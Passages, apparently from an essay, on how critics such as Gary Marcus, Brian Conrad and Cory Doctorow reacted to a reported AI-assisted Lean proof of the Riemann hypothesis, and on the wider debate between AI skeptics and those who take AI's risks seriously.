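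Alpöge also made things worse by joking that a written proof ran to 250,000 pages. Many people, including Marcus, took him literally. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later explained he just finds large numbers funny. He also conceded that his Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

Informed critics had other objections. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand, according to Off the Kuff. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% sure the proof was right, but warned that people had to check that the code proved the intended statement. This was done in the third check the next day.

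Singal writes that Marcus took the woman's side and helped to spread her claims. If so, he soon changed his position. On November 22 Marcus called the result amazing, but he denied that Claude could have managed it without Alpöge, questioned how innovative the proof was, and doubted that it meant much for other fields or for profits. He quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract. Marcus was now treating the proof as correct, while the viral posts appealed to people who expected AI's successes to be fake.

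### Distrust of companies and doubt about methods

Many people dislike AI for reasons unrelated to scaling laws. In June 2026 SoylentNews reposted the introduction to a Jacobin interview with the writer Cory Doctorow, which listed layoffs blamed on AI, customer service chatbots that give false information, environmentally destructive data centers, and low-quality AI content on social media. Some of these complaints would be stronger if the technology worked better. A worker who loses her job to a machine is no better off if the machine can do the work. Doctorow thinks it is unproductive to ask whether AI can do a person's job, because a boss only has to believe a salesman's claim that it can before replacing that person.

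In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into people who think it is real and dangerous and people who think it is fake and "sucks". He blamed Marcus for inspiring the second group. Riley (2024) replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that Newton was wrong about who the skeptics were and what they believed. Marcus doesn't fit the second group well, since he had told the Senate that AI was among the most world-changing technologies ever. But the people who passed on the false refutation do resemble that group.

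Treating "AI" as one thing may even help AI companies. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that the term doesn't refer to one coherent thing, so protesting against it as a single force reinforces the industry's hype. A campaign against a particular data center, or against a chatbot that gives medical advice, has a target whose owners can respond, and its case doesn't depend on whether language models will reach AGI.

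### Corrections and complacency

The critics' most useful public work was on reliability. Marcus told lawmakers in 2023 that chatbots make up evidence, when millions of people had only just started using them, and courts soon had to deal with the results. Reporters could also ask critics for a response when an executive promised AGI within two years, and many of those promises failed. The critics' overall effect is hard to judge, since investment kept growing and Congress neither created the proposed agency nor passed the bill.

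The harm came mostly from claims about timing and from how other people interpreted and used them. Readers who heard in 2024 and 2025 that AI had hit a wall had less reason to prepare for the systems of 2026, and officials who wanted to dismiss warnings could cite a disappointing product launch. When LeCun mocked the idea of superintelligence after the Riemann proof, one user told him that he sounded the way the user had in 2024, when the user mocked ChatGPT for miscounting the letters in "strawberry" (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

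Public debate about the proof soon split between alarm and reassurance. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, calling the proof the "obvious coal mine canary" that people had named in advance. The article also considers the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. Even then, banks, hospitals and power grids run on code, so a government would be wrong to wait until AI could handle everyday tasks such as planning a wedding before it took hacking seriously.
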